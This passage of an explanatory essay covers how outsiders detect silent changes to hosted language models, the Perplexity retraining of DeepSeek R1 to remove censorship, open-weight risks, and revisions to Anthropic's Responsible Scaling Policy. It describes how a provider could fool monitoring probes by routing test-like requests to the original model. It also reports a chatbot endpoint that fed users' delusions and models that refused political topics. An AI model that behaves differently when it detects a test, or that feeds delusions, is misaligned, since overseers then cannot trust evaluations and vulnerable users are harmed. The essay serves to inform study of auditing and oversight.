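Chauvin and colleagues couldn't use the 5 percent threshold. Testing 189 endpoints every hour means 4,536 tests a day, so about 227 a day would raise a false alarm even if no provider changed anything. *Sequential statistical inference for Large Language Models* (2026) describes a standard trade-off, in which fewer false alarms mean slower or missed detections. The team chose a very strict rule, comparing each day's 24 samples with the previous day's and flagging a change only if S was above 1.0 and at least 12 standard deviations above that endpoint's recent average. An S of 1.0 means that the typical token's probability moved by a factor of about 2.7. The invented example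 above, with an S of 0.25, would not have been flagged.

They still found 37 suspected changes, on 29 endpoints at 7 providers.

| Provider | Endpoints | Combined years of watching | Suspected changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chutes | 71 | 13.0 | 11 |
| Fireworks | 14 | 4.1 | 9 |
| Nebius | 36 | 8.2 | 7 |
| Lambda | 18 | 3.2 | 6 |
| Azure | 4 | 1.6 | 2 |
| Crusoe | 4 | 1.1 | 1 |
| xAI | 14 | 2.8 | 1 |
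| OpenAI | 19 | 6.9 | 0 |
| Hyperbolic | 8 | 1.8 | 0 |
| DeepSeek | 1 | 0.1 | 0 |

The monitoring detected no changes in OpenAI's 19 endpoints. That probably isn't luck, since at the average rate for all endpoints, about six would have changed. The one whose readings the researchers published was a dated version of GPT-4o, the sort of endpoint that a provider promises not to change. A small fine-tuning update could still have fallen below the detection threshold.

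Of the 37 changes, 34 affected open-weight models. Most of the endpoints served such models, but those endpoints also changed more often. If OpenAI, xAI and Azure are counted as the hosts of closed models, the other hosts had roughly four times as many changes per year of monitoring. Customers might assume the reverse because an open model's published weights are fixed, but a company that hosts the model can compress, adjust or replace it without changing the endpoint's name.

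Chauvin and colleagues asked some of the providers about earlier suspected changes in June and July 2025. xAI and Fireworks didn't answer. Lambda and Nebius said they couldn't share details, and Nebius added that it makes changes regularly.

Other researchers have compared hosts' answers with those of a trusted copy of the model instead of with the hosts' own earlier answers. A study using model equality testing found that 11 of 31 endpoints serving Meta's Llama models gave answers that didn't fit the published weights. *One Token Is Enough* (Bruckner, 2026) asked 165 models for things like a random number between 1 and 100, in four languages. Models' answers to such requests aren't truly random, and each model is biased in its own way, so the spread of answers works as a fingerprint. In 10 of 34 cases where two providers offered the same model, their fingerprints were as far apart as those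 of different models. The full test has an error rate of about 7 percent, so one or two of the ten could be mistakes. Both studies concern whether a host serves the advertised model at all, which is a more basic question than whether it changes the model later.

### Inputs where two answers tie

Log-probability tracking requires an endpoint to report log probabilities. Only 23 percent of the reachable endpoints on OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to many providers, did so. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues, 2026) therefore introduces a test called B3IT that uses only the endpoint's answers.

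The method relies on temperature, which controls how randomly a model picks each token. At temperature zero, the model should always pick its top-ranked token. For most inputs, that token ranks well ahead of the others, so a slight change in the weights doesn't affect the output. But for some inputs, which the researchers call border inputs, two tokens are almost exactly tied, and the endpoint alternates between them because of rounding. A tiny change in the weights can break the tie, and then the endpoint gives the same answer every time.

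Their theory explains why this works so well. The strength of the signal, relative to the noise of random sampling, is

**SNR² = (1/τ²) · hᵀJᵀΣJh**

where τ is the temperature, h the direction in which the weights moved, J the sensitivity of the tokens' scores to the weights, and Σ a measure of how spread out the answers are. As the temperature approaches zero, 1/τ² grows without limit. If one token leads, Σ shrinks even faster and the signal disappears. If two tokens tie, Σ stays about the same size and the signal grows without limit.

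Border inputs are easy to find. The researchers sent random one-token inputs three times each at temperature zero and kept any that produced more than one answer. They searched 131 endpoints from 34 providers and found at least one border input on 78 percent of them.

To monitor an endpoint, the researchers sampled five border inputs 50 times each as a reference, then three times each per day. Three samples are so few that, if two tokens are equally likely, all three will match a quarter of the time even if the model hasn't changed. But this will happen for all five inputs at once only about one time in a thousand, and the researchers counted only shifts that lasted at least four days. On the same kind of deliberately altered models as before, the method reached an AUC of 0.9 at $2.20 a year. The best version of model equality testing cost $67 to reach 0.88.

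They ran this on 53 endpoints for 23 days and found eight changes, one of which has an explanation. On January 29, 2026, the hosting company Together AI began routing requests for Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.3 to Ministral-3-14B-Instruct-2512, a different model with twice as many parameters. Together had listed the switch in its public changelog, so Chauvin's *Cheaply detecting changes in LLM APIs* says it happened "silently (though with a public announcement)". A customer who didn't read the changelog would have kept using the old name and received the new model's answers.

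### Detecting a change without knowing what it was

The Together case is unusual because someone outside the company could confirm it. The 37 earlier detections have no such confirmation, so nobody knows how many were real or how many real changes the strict rule missed.

Some of the changes were probably harmless. On one Chutes endpoint the tokens changed while their probabilities stayed the same, which suggests a superficial fix to the software that turns text into tokens. But infrastructure changes can also do damage. In 2025, server bugs at Anthropic degraded Claude's answers for weeks before anyone found them, and at worst affected 16 percent of requests to Claude Sonnet 4.

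Outsiders who detect a shift can't determine by more testing of the same kind whether the provider retrained the model, rewrote a hidden prompt or added a filter. Camargo (2026) proves this in *The Invisible Editorial Layer*. A provider can leave a model's weights alone and adjust its token scores as it runs. By adding to each score the logarithm of the ratio between the token's desired probability and its original one, the provider can produce any pattern of answers the original model was capable of. A second provider could train a model to produce exactly that pattern with no adjustment. Someone who sees only the answers can't tell the two systems apart.

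This makes detection less of a threat to the provider's reputation. In the exit-cost formula, the tests raise p a great deal, but r, the reputation lost, stays small when a critic can say only that an endpoint's numbers changed in August. Lambda and Nebius declined to explain, and it's hard to see how that hurt them.

### Testing the protection itself

To learn whether users lost a protection, somebody has to test for it. *What do AI chatbots do after users decline therapeutic redirection* (2026) tested 17 chatbots in 150 conversations each, in which a simulated user disclosed suicidal thoughts and then turned down every suggestion to seek help. It counted how many times the user refused before each chatbot stopped recommending help. It also compared older and newer versions in five model lines, and the large differences were all in OpenAI's.

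*LLM Spirals of Delusion* (Kirgis, Hawriluk and colleagues, 2026) found that an OpenAI endpoint's behavior changed while its name stayed the same. The researchers had one model play a user sliding into delusion or conspiracy thinking for 20 turns, and graded how the chatbot responded. In August 2025, the endpoint "gpt-5-chat-latest" showed about ten times as much harmful behavior, such as feeding the delusion, as helpful behavior. By early October the balance had reversed. The improvement broke no promise, since "latest" means that OpenAI may move the name to a newer version. The comparison also rests on only 14 scenarios, and the August data came from an earlier benchmark. Still, a safety assessment of that endpoint published in August would have been out of date two months later.

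The same study shows why apps are harder to monitor than endpoints. OpenAI offered special endpoints so that researchers could evaluate the models behind ChatGPT, but GPT-4o referred people to outside help 40 times as often in the app as through its endpoint. The app may add its own instructions and filters. Research assistants had to test the app by copying and pasting every message by hand, which is why the study has only 56 conversations. Most of these protections are for ordinary people, who use the app.

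Behavioral tests have the same noise problem as the one-letter probe, and most studies don't account for it. Kaplan proposes calibrating them like a laboratory scale. The tester first compares two samples from the same unchanged model, which should show no difference, and then checks that the test responds to a known dose. To create the doses, Kaplan fine-tuned two small open models on medical advice, varying the share that was subtly harmful. The test could reliably detect shifts of a few percentage points in behaviors such as refusing harmful requests. A single overall score would have missed the shift, because only some behaviors changed.

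Even when three quarters of its training advice was harmful, the model that reasons before it answers gave answers that looked no worse than those of a model trained on good advice. With reasoning switched off, the same model got steadily worse as the share of harmful advice rose. A safety test at the default setting could therefore pass a model that behaves badly once the provider shortens its reasoning to save money. Providers do adjust how long their models reason, and OpenAI shortened it by accident in January 2026. Kaplan's models are small and he altered them on purpose, so it isn't clear how much of this effect occurs in commercial models.

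These tests cost far more than sending "x", so it makes sense to combine the two. The cheap probe can run every hour and trigger the long conversations when it detects a change. Chauvin and colleagues recommend a similar approach.

### How a provider could get around the probes

A provider could easily spot a request that contains only the letter "x" and asks for one token back, so it could send such requests to the original model and everything else to a cheaper one. Chauvin and colleagues think this would be risky, because getting caught would look much worse than an undisclosed update. That is plausible for a big company with a reputation to protect, but less so for a small host competing on price.

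Testers can also disguise their questions. Bruckner's probes are everyday requests that a tester can reword endlessly. Zhu, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test*, use normal user questions and ask each one only once. They then ask their own copy of the model the same question many times and see where the provider's answer ranks among the results. If the models are the same, the ranks should be spread evenly across questions. *DiFR* (2025) also relies on a trusted copy and can detect heavy quantization almost perfectly from 300 tokens of output. Outsiders have no copy of closed models such as ChatGPT or Claude, so they can't use either method on them.

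Providers can make monitoring harder without cheating. In September 2025, OpenAI began requiring at least 16 tokens of output from its GPT-4.1 models when customers reached them through OpenRouter, though not on its own API. *Rethinking Verbalized Confidence for LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) reports that newer closed models increasingly restrict log probabilities, and that the newest release in several model families doesn't offer them in a usable form. Providers have a decent reason to restrict them, since researchers have used log probabilities to extract secret details of a model's design. B3IT doesn't need log probabilities, but it failed on two endpoints that hid the model's reasoning, because the first token of output was hidden too.

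### Proof instead of detection

Ideally the provider would prove which model produced each answer. One way is to run the model inside a secure area of a chip that issues a signed statement of what code it is running. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) estimates that this method is two to three years from practical use. Cloud companies already sell the hardware for other purposes, but none of the four big vendors Ansari examined offers the method to customers of its models, and Anthropic and OpenAI don't document it. Customers would also have to trust the chip maker.

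The alternative is a mathematical proof that reveals nothing about the weights. *FlashProve-Next* (Song, 2026) describes a prototype in which the provider publishes a sealed commitment to its weights and hidden prompts, then attaches a proof to each answer. The provider could still change the model, but it would have to publish a new commitment, so it could no longer do so secretly. For now, one proof for a very small model takes about seven and a half minutes on a graphics chip. At the default settings, a provider could skip just under half of the computation and still pass, because the proof checks only a sample. *From Models to Services* (2026) still lists verification at commercial scale as an open problem.

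More simply, Chauvin asks providers to disclose every change to their models or infrastructure and to return log probabilities wherever copying isn't a threat. The law currently gives outsiders little help with either. Ansari points out that the computing thresholds in AI rules apply to training, not to how a company runs the model afterwards. California's SB 1047 would have required developers to get third-party safety determinations, but the governor vetoed it. Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Behavioural Assurance Cannot Verify the Safety Claims Governance Now Demands*, note that its successor, SB 53, replaced those determinations with disclosure and incident reports, which the companies write themselves.

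## Open model weights: the case of DeepSeek-R1

Outsiders need statistical tests to detect changes in a model behind an endpoint because they can't see the model itself. Anyone who has downloaded an open-weight model can confirm that their copy hasn't changed by computing its hash, a short string of characters that would almost certainly be different if even one digit of the file changed.

A downloaded copy of the model runs on someone else's computer without contacting the maker. The maker can publish an improved version but can't install it on that computer or take back the old one. The copy's answers also depend on the system prompt and the software around the model, and whoever runs the copy controls both.

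A hospital that has spent half a year testing an open-weight model on its discharge letters can therefore keep that exact model, and a government can do the same with a model that answers questions about benefits. GPT-4o's admirers won six more months of access by protesting. If OpenAI had published the weights, they could have kept the model indefinitely, provided they could pay for the computers to run it.

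Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, put the case for open weights well in an open letter of July 2024, writing that many organizations don't want to depend on a supplier that can change their model, alter the terms of use or stop serving them. If he is right, open weights solve the commitment problem without requiring anyone to trust the provider's intentions.

### A release that nobody can take back

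The Chinese company DeepSeek released R1 on January 20, 2025. R1 is a reasoning model, meaning it writes out a chain of thought before it answers. It came close to OpenAI's best reasoning models at a much lower cost, and The Decoder's *Perplexity AI removes Chinese censorship from Deepseek R1* reports that Nvidia, which makes the chips most AI companies rely on, lost $589 billion in market value in a single day.

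DeepSeek published R1 under the MIT license, which lets anyone use, modify and sell the model as long as they keep the license notice attached. No clause lets DeepSeek withdraw that permission. In May 2025 DeepSeek released a revised R1 and moved its own service to it, but people who had downloaded the January version still had it.

The U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission's *Two Loops* (2026) distinguishes open-weight models from fully open-source ones, whose developers also release the code and training data. DeepSeek didn't publish R1's training data, so someone with a copy of the model can inspect every weight without learning why it behaves as it does.

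### What R1 wouldn't discuss

Users soon noticed that R1 avoided subjects sensitive to the Chinese government. Part of this came from DeepSeek's service. *Information Suppression in Large Language Models* (2025) describes an experiment in February and March 2025 that tested R1 through DeepSeek's API, in Chinese, on 646 politically sensitive topics and 20 harmless ones for comparison. Sometimes the API returned the error message "Content Exists Risk" instead of an answer. That looks like a filter outside the model, and downloaded copies don't include DeepSeek's filters.

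Other refusals were in the weights. According to *R1dacted* (2025), R1 was the first locally run model to show such censorship, which had mainly appeared in web chatbots. On these subjects, R1 skipped its usual reasoning and either declined to answer or gave a stock reply that was positive about China.

*Discovering Forbidden Topics in Language Models* (Rager, Wendler and colleagues, 2025) compared Meta's open-weight Llama with a smaller R1, a 70-billion-parameter model that DeepSeek made by training Llama further to reason like R1. Llama discussed Tibet, protests, human rights and the other subjects the researchers classed as sensitive to the Chinese Communist Party, but DeepSeek's version refused in every one of those categories. In a balanced sample of 300 answers, DeepSeek's version had skipped its reasoning in 96 percent of the refusals. Skipped reasoning didn't prove censorship, because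 it also occurred in short harmless answers. The researchers couldn't tell whether DeepSeek had trained the refusals in on purpose or the model had picked them up from its data.

A copy of a model that its developer cannot update keeps its censorship along with its good behavior. Anyone who wanted R1 without the refusals had to change the model.

### How Perplexity changed it

In February 2025, Perplexity, an American AI search company, trained R1 further on sensitive topics and published the new weights as R1 1776. According to eWeek, Perplexity said it couldn't use R1's reasoning without first dealing with the model's bias and censorship. R1's MIT license let Perplexity modify and publish the model without asking DeepSeek.

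To test the result, Perplexity assembled more than 1,000 questions in several languages. Human annotators and other language models judged how likely each model was to dodge a question or give a sanitized answer. Perplexity's model card, *R1 1776*, says the new model provides "unbiased, accurate, and factual information". The test supports the narrower claim that the model stopped dodging questions, since a model can answer every question and still be wrong or slanted. Perplexity also wrote the questions and ran the test itself.

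The retraining doesn't seem to have made the model less capable. *DeepSeek-R1 Uncensored*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, compares the two models on general knowledge, reading and mathematics benchmarks and describes R1 1776 as wider in scope and no worse in overall performance.

Rager and colleagues then found a problem that Perplexity's own test had missed. They ran the 70-billion-parameter R1 1776 at full precision and in a copy compressed to 8 bits per number, which costs less to run. The compressed copy refused ten groups of politically sensitive topics, none of which the full-precision model refused. Perplexity's API behaved like the compressed copy, and a Perplexity engineer confirmed that the company had evaluated the full-precision model but was serving a compressed one. Perplexity had fixed this by April 8, 2025.

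Nobody at Perplexity seems to have wanted the refusals back. They returned as a side effect of an ordinary cost-saving measure. Outsiders could compare the two versions because Perplexity had published the weights. With a closed model, they would have seen only that the API refused.

### Availability is what lasts

Llama's answers to political questions changed three times. DeepSeek's training added refusals, Perplexity's training removed them, and compression restored them. Meta controlled none of these changes. Anyone who has a model's weights can remove its protections through training, or add better ones.

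Publishing a model's weights therefore keeps the model available but lets whoever runs a copy change its behavior. If a maker trains its model to send suicidal users to a helpline and then publishes the weights, that version will exist for as long as somebody keeps the files. However, a company running it in a companionship app could still train it to stop sending users to the helpline.

Critics think this outweighs the benefits. The House Homeland Security Committee and House Select Committee on China (2026) argued this forcefully in a joint report in November, after a seven-month investigation of Chinese open-weight models. In the foreword, the committees' Republican chairmen, Andrew Garbarino and John Moolenaar, cite the newest model from the Chinese company Zhipu. An American developer had found that it could build complete cyberattack tools on its own, about as well as Mythos Preview,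 an American model that had been considered too dangerous for general release five months earlier. The chairmen say that anybody can strip the Zhipu model's safeguards for a few thousand dollars' worth of computing.

In the early autumn of 2026, several large South Korean banks suffered breaches within days of each other. The attacker reportedly used a Chinese open-source hacking tool that ran on a DeepSeek model. A provider that hosts its own model can close an abuser's account or fix a weak safeguard, but once it releases the weights, it can do neither for copies that others have already downloaded.

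Advocates and critics agree that nobody can recall a published model. This protects a hospital that has tested the model, but it also protects an attacker who has the same rights to the model and uses it against a bank. I don't think either side has an answer to the other, and whether the benefit or the risk matters more depends mainly on how much damage the particular model can do.

### Most people use somebody else's copy

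The full R1 has 671 billion parameters, which take up about 670 gigabytes at one byte each. A computer running the model has to hold nearly all of that in fast memory. A hospital group can afford such a machine, but very few individuals can. Most people reached R1 through DeepSeek's free app. The think tank IFP told Congress that people used the app more than 800 million times in March 2025.

People who use a hosted copy depend on the host, and monitoring has shown that hosts alter open models without saying so. Zhu and colleagues note that a host may do this by running a misconfigured component without realizing it. Unlike users of a closed model, dissatisfied customers may be able to switch to another company that hosts the same weights.

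A private copy also becomes outdated. R1 has no information about events after its training, so if a crisis line changes its number, the copy will keep giving the old one unless someone adds a correction. When researchers discover a new way to trick the model, the holder has to write a fix, pay somebody to write one, or switch to a newer model and repeat all the testing. By October 2026 DeepSeek had published V4-Pro, with 1.6 trillion parameters. Someone who kept R1 for its predictable behavior was giving up a good deal of capability, and the gap in ability grows with every new release.

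### When the maker stops publishing

Holders of old weights therefore care whether the maker will publish the next ones, and no license commits it to doing so. Meta's practice changed in about a year. It released the Llama 4 models with open weights in April 2025. That July, a year after his letter praising openness, Zuckerberg wrote that safety concerns would require Meta to be careful about what it open-sourced. In April 2026 Meta launched Muse Spark, the first model from its new superintelligence lab, without publishing the weights, though it said it hoped to open future versions.

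Every downloaded copy of Llama still worked. But a business that had chosen Llama so that no supplier could change the terms now had to keep using an aging model or switch to another company's. Meta broke no contract, and its earlier enthusiasm gave nobody a right to the next model.

Licenses can also become more restrictive. The House chairmen report that some new Chinese licenses require large commercial users to negotiate separate agreements. That doesn't affect anyone using R1 under its MIT license, but it may affect them if they want to use R1's successor.

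### What governments can do

Governments can interfere when a company releases a model or when somebody uses it. China has started with release. On October 16, 2026, its commerce and science ministries (2026) published a draft that would add 23 AI technologies to the country's export control list, and took comments until November 15. Until the final list takes effect, companies must register before transferring any of the listed technologies abroad.

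The draft is fairly lenient toward open models. It exempts technology already public through open-source release or academic papers. New open-source releases of controlled technology would need a license, but according to the commerce ministry's published answers to journalists (2026), approval would be automatic and nearly immediate. Foreigners could keep using Chinese models through apps and APIs. The controls would cover installing a restricted model on servers abroad, with easier terms for a company's own cloud.

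Rong (2026), in a Chinese current affairs magazine, explains that a model counts as restricted if it meets any one of several criteria, including training that used at least 10²⁶ operations, a size of at least two trillion parameters, or a place in the world's top ten for ability. DeepSeek's V4-Pro is in the top ten, but the rules would hardly affect it because its full weights are already public under an MIT license. ERNIE 5.0, a closed model with more than two trillion parameters, can't use the exemption for public weights.

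By October 22, DeepSeek and MiniMax, another Chinese developer, had completed the registration for releasing models openly and licensing them overseas, according to a state-media account cited in *China won't stop its AI from going global* (2026). The requirements seem light for now, but the draft would still give Beijing a say over each new release, and an automatic license can become a discretionary one. AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) cites a July Reuters report that officials had discussed with Alibaba, ByteDance and others whether to restrict foreign access to the most advanced models. If Beijing did so, people outside China could do little except keep the copies they already had.

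In the United States, the House chairmen examined the use of Chinese open models at Airbnb, DoorDash and Anysphere, which makes the coding tool Cursor. They found that companies choose these models because they are cheap, easy to customize and perform well. *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke* (Smalley, 2026) lists some of their report's 12 recommendations, including barring Chinese models from federal contract work and sensitive infrastructure. The chairmen don't object to open weights as such, since they also want an American open-weight program. In September, Congress advanced a bill to promote American open models and publicize the risks of Chinese ones (*Congress advances new bill to give US edge in open-source AI race*, The Star, 2026).

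Smalley describes the report as warning that removing the models later would take several years and cost taxpayers billions. In the foreword, those figures come from a comparison with Huawei and ZTE, whose network equipment Congress paid $5 billion to replace. The foreword says replacing AI models and the products built on them can take months. Months seems more plausible for a single company, because changing a model doesn't require replacing equipment on cell towers. Finding the models may be harder than replacing them, since a company can download one, adapt it, rename it and put it into products that don't mention its origin.

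This is also the best evidence for the advocates' claim. Two committee chairmen who strongly want these models out of use can't get the maker to switch them off. They have to persuade American companies to stop using them, or get Congress or federal agencies to forbid it.

### Who can undo what

The answers to the five questions about reversal differ for a copy someone runs privately, a copy on a host's servers, and the version the maker hasn't released yet.

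| | Privately run copy | Hosted copy | Next version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who can reverse it? | The holder; a government can forbid its use | The host | The maker, or its government |
| How fast? | Minutes for the holder; months or years for a ban | Minutes | At once, by not publishing |
| Who would notice? | The holder, by checking the hash | Testers who compare it with the published weights | Everyone who was waiting for it |
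| Who can object, and with what? | The holder, by contesting a ban in court or politics | Customers, by moving to another host | Customers and developers, by complaining |
| What does reversal cost? | The maker can't do it at any price | Little, unless customers find out and leave | Some goodwill |

The holder in the first column is usually a company. Airbnb runs customized versions of Qwen, Alibaba's open-weight model, on servers in the United States, and its AI assistant handles about 80,000 guest and host interactions a day, according to Bot Mutiny's *Airbnb, DoorDash, Cursor Use Chinese AI, House Says* (2026), a blog summary of the House report. Airbnb can change those copies whenever it likes, but Alibaba can't. A guest arguing with the assistant about a refund can't see its instructions any better than a ChatGPT user can see OpenAI's.

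## A written safety pledge revised by its author: Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy

Anthropic's best-known promise is its Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP), which sets out what the company will do as its models become able to help cause a catastrophe. Anthropic keeps the old versions online, so readers can compare them to see what has changed. It was the first AI company to publish a frontier safety framework. Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis for the research organization GovAI, count 11 other companies that followed.

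The RSP went through nine versions between September 2023 and July 2026. Every revision was certain to be detected (p = 1 in the exit-cost formula), so the policy is a good test of how well publicity alone can protect a promise that its author is free to rewrite.

### The promise of 2023

Originally, if a model reached a certain level of dangerous ability, the policy required Anthropic to have a matching set of safeguards in place, called an AI Safety Level (ASL). ASL-3, for example, dealt mainly with people of modest means trying to make chemical or biological weapons. Anthropic left ASL-4 and above mostly undefined and hoped to fill them in later.

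Anthropic (2023) presented version 1.0 as a public commitment that would change over time but set "clear expectations and accountability" from the start. It defined catastrophic risks as an AI model directly causing devastation on the scale of thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. Anthropic would "pause the scaling and/or delay the deployment of new models" if its ability to build bigger models outpaced its ability to follow the safety procedures. In *Responsible Capability Scaling*, a statement welcoming the British government's support for such policies, the company called this perhaps the most notable part of the RSP.

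The one exception was that Anthropic might loosen its own restrictions in an "extreme emergency", such as when a reckless bad actor was about to cause a global catastrophe, if AI could help with the defense.

### How the wording moved

| Version | In force from | Anthropic's commitment to stop | Way out |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | September 19, 2023 | Pause training or delay release whenever safeguards lag behind abilities | An "extreme emergency" |
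| 2.0 | October 15, 2024 | Not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without measures that keep risk acceptable | A rival passes a danger threshold without equivalent safeguards, or is about to |
| 2.2 | May 14, 2025 | The same sentence | The same |
| 3.0 | February 24, 2026 | Delay only in two situations that depend on competitors | Either situation ends |
| 3.4 | July 8, 2026 | The same two, plus a statement that Anthropic would "strongly consider" pausing in other cases | The same |

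In version 2.0 of its policy, Anthropic greatly widened the exception to its safety commitment. It could now lower its safeguards because a competitor was being careless, provided that it admitted the overall risk and pressed the US government to act. A reader comparing only the summaries at the front of the policy would have missed this change. The summary in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2024) still described a commitment not to train or deploy dangerous models without adequate safeguards, and Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) repeated it word for word.

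Anthropic also cut back specific commitments. In March 2025, with version 2.1, it dropped a commitment to define the tests for each safety level before building models at the level below. In May 2025, the month it first activated ASL-3, it rewrote a footnote so that ASL-3 security no longer had to stop sophisticated insiders, meaning employees capable of stealing the model. The company argued that the weapons risk came from large numbers of outside users tricking the model, and that a few employees stealing it would hardly add to that risk. The argument is reasonable, but Anthropic made it just as the standard was starting to apply.

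Some of the breaches were tiny. Anthropic's page of policy updates (2026) lists the lapses the company found when it reviewed the RSP's first year, including a round of tests finished three days late. In response, Anthropic extended the interval between tests from three months to six.

### What version 3.0 removed

Version 3.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) is a complete rewrite that removes the sentence about not training or deploying dangerous models. In it, Anthropic separates what it plans to do regardless of what others do from what it recommends for the whole industry, and writes that it "cannot commit" to following the recommendations unilaterally.

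Anthropic moved several earlier commitments into the list of recommendations, including security strong enough to stop hackers working for a state from stealing model weights, a standard the think tank RAND calls Security Level 4. It also stopped specifying safeguards more than one level ahead and removed nuclear and radiological weapons from its listed risks without saying why.

Under version 2.2's rules on automated AI research, Anthropic had to write an "affirmative case" if a model could do all the work of one of its entry-level remote researchers. This document would explain how the company had reduced the danger of the model pursuing goals of its own. On February 10, 2026, Anthropic announced that Claude Opus 4.6 hadn't reached that threshold, but that this was getting harder to rule out with confidence. Two weeks later, version 3.0 replaced the threshold with a much higher one, a model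 able to compress two years of AI progress into one. The public still got much of what an affirmative case would have contained, because Anthropic had already committed to publishing sabotage risk reports for its strongest models and published one for Opus 4.6. But the obligation tied to the lower threshold disappeared just as Anthropic's models were approaching it.

Anthropic kept all the safeguards it was already using. According to Williams and Freund, it used to start from strong future safeguards that it could lower if competitors didn't match them. Now it starts from weaker ones and will adopt stronger ones only if competitors do or if it has a clear lead.

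### When Anthropic must still delay

The two remaining commitments to delay are in an appendix to version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in force from July 8. They apply only to "highly capable" models, meaning those that cross the new threshold for automated research.

1. If Anthropic has such a model, or soon will, and has clear evidence that no competitor is close behind, it will delay development and release until it can argue strongly that catastrophic risk is contained. The duty ends once Anthropic no longer believes it has a significant lead.
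2. If there is strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, or about to have one, can make that argument, Anthropic will delay until its own precautions are at least as good as theirs.

Under a third commitment, if a rival adopts a better safeguard that Anthropic could copy at similar cost, Anthropic will make a significant effort to match it, but will not necessarily delay.

The appendix leaves a large gap. If three companies are within a few months of one another and one of them is careless, neither commitment to delay applies, because Anthropic has no clear lead and not every competitor is safe. People who welcomed the original pledge were worried about this kind of race.

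The threshold is high. Anthropic will treat it as crossed if its models could replace its entire research and engineering staff at up to five times the cost, or if AI has plausibly doubled the rate of progress. Doubling the rate means making two years of progress in one, which is harder than it sounds because yearly gains multiply. If computing power and algorithms each normally improve threefold in a year, the combined gain is 3 × 3 = 9 times, and two years of gains would be 9 × 9 = 81 times. Version 3.4 also settled a disputed case by specifying that the threshold isn't crossed if AI tools make research dramatically faster than it would have been without them, but other factors slow it down so that the overall pace stays constant.

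### What Anthropic added

In exchange, Anthropic took on new duties to publish. It keeps a Frontier Safety Roadmap of goals for security, alignment and misuse prevention, which it says are not hard commitments, and it grades itself on them. One goal was to build an internal system that could find ways around its safeguards against chemical and biological weapons at least as well as all the outsiders it pays to report such weaknesses. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026) records the goal as completed on October 6, nearly three months early, after a comparison with outside testers' results between April and September. Anthropic therefore seems to be working through the list, although it chose this goal and judged the result itself.

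Anthropic also publishes Risk Reports every three to six months, which cover some models that it uses only internally. If Anthropic defends going ahead mainly by pointing to the risks that other companies' models already pose, its board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body meant to protect the company's mission, must both approve the report. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who oversees the policy, can approve other reports themselves.

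Anthropic must get outside review of a report only if the trust requests it, or if the report covers a highly capable model and is so heavily redacted that readers can't judge its conclusions. Reviewers may not have a financial stake in Anthropic and have 30 days to comment publicly. Version 3.2, in April 2026, gave the trust the right to request a review and approve the reviewers, so not every revision since February has loosened the rules. But version 3.4 cut the audience for unredacted reports from all staff with ordinary clearance to at least 200 people, because some details were too sensitive to share so widely.

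### Who agreed, and who was told

The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer propose changes to the RSP, and the board approves them after consulting the trust, whose consent isn't required. Anthropic must publish the new text, with a record of the changes, by the day it takes effect.

That rule requires no advance notice, and Anthropic gave the public none for version 3.0. It announced the rewrite on February 24, the same day the new version took effect. Customers, employees and anyone else who had relied on the old pledge could object only afterwards.

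To deal with this kind of situation, Kydland and Prescott proposed that new rules take effect only after two years. Two years would be far too long in AI, but even six months' notice for any change that weakens a safeguard would have helped. Critics could have made their case while the old rule still applied, and Anthropic couldn't have loosened the policy in time for its next model, though it could still have tightened its rules immediately.

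### Anthropic's reasons

In a post the same day, Anthropic (2026) gave blurry thresholds as one reason for the rewrite. Its models passed most of the quick biology tests, so it could no longer argue that they were safe, but the tests didn't show that they were dangerous. Anthropic supported a long laboratory trial, and the results were still ambiguous. Such studies also take so long that stronger models are available before the results are in.

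Anthropic had also hoped that governments would step in by the time the expensive safeguards were required. Instead, political priorities shifted toward competitiveness and growth, and safety efforts made little progress in Washington. Some of the later safeguards might be impossible for one company to implement alone. Anthropic cites RAND's judgment that its top security standard, Level 5, is "currently not possible" and will probably need help from national security agencies. That explains why a company wouldn't promise Level 5, but Anthropic also withdrew its commitment to Level 4, where the obstacle seems to be cost and lost time.

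The main argument is that if one careful developer stops while the others continue, the developers with the weakest protections set the pace, and the careful one can no longer do useful safety research on the most advanced models. Pausing alone might therefore leave the world less safe. Anthropic concedes that this hasn't happened yet but thinks it likely enough to prepare for.

Williams and Freund find another reason in the company's case for the rewrite. Under the old rules, declaring that a model had crossed a threshold could trigger enormous costs or even a pause, so Anthropic had an incentive not to declare it, which could distort the evidence the rules depended on.

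### The critics' reply

The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, agrees that admitting the change was better than quietly breaking the rule later, but he still counts the change as a broken promise. Under version 2, Anthropic could relax its safeguards if another company crossed a danger threshold first, but now it is willing to be the first to cross. He doesn't accept that this was a natural update to a document Anthropic had always described as evolving.

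Much of the dispute is about what Anthropic let people believe. Mowshowitz reproduces an exchange in which Evan Hubinger, an Anthropic researcher, told a skeptic that the conditions for a pause were very clear and that the skeptic obviously hadn't read the policy. Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum LessWrong, says Anthropic employees told him more than a dozen times that the RSP bound them to a mast. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* reports that a board member used the same image to defend the new policy, as a flexible alternative to "tying [ourselves] to the mast". But the RSP did not bind Anthropic the way Ulysses was bound, because the board could change it whenever it agreed with the chief executive.

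Habryka thinks the old policy was unworkable and that Anthropic was right to drop it. He objects that Anthropic had already benefited from the pledge, which was part of the reason people took jobs there or stopped criticizing the company. This is the time inconsistency problem from the flood plain example. By 2026 Anthropic had received the goodwill from its 2023 pledge, and only the burden of keeping the promise remained.

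Anthropic comes close to saying that it weakened the pledge because keeping it had become expensive. It writes that it could meet ASL-3 alone "at reasonable costs" and that this might not be true of higher levels. It kept the affordable part and turned much of the expensive part into advice for the industry. The defense is that the expensive part would not have improved safety unless other companies had joined in. That may be true, but Anthropic would have had to pay for it, so it had a financial interest in reaching that conclusion.

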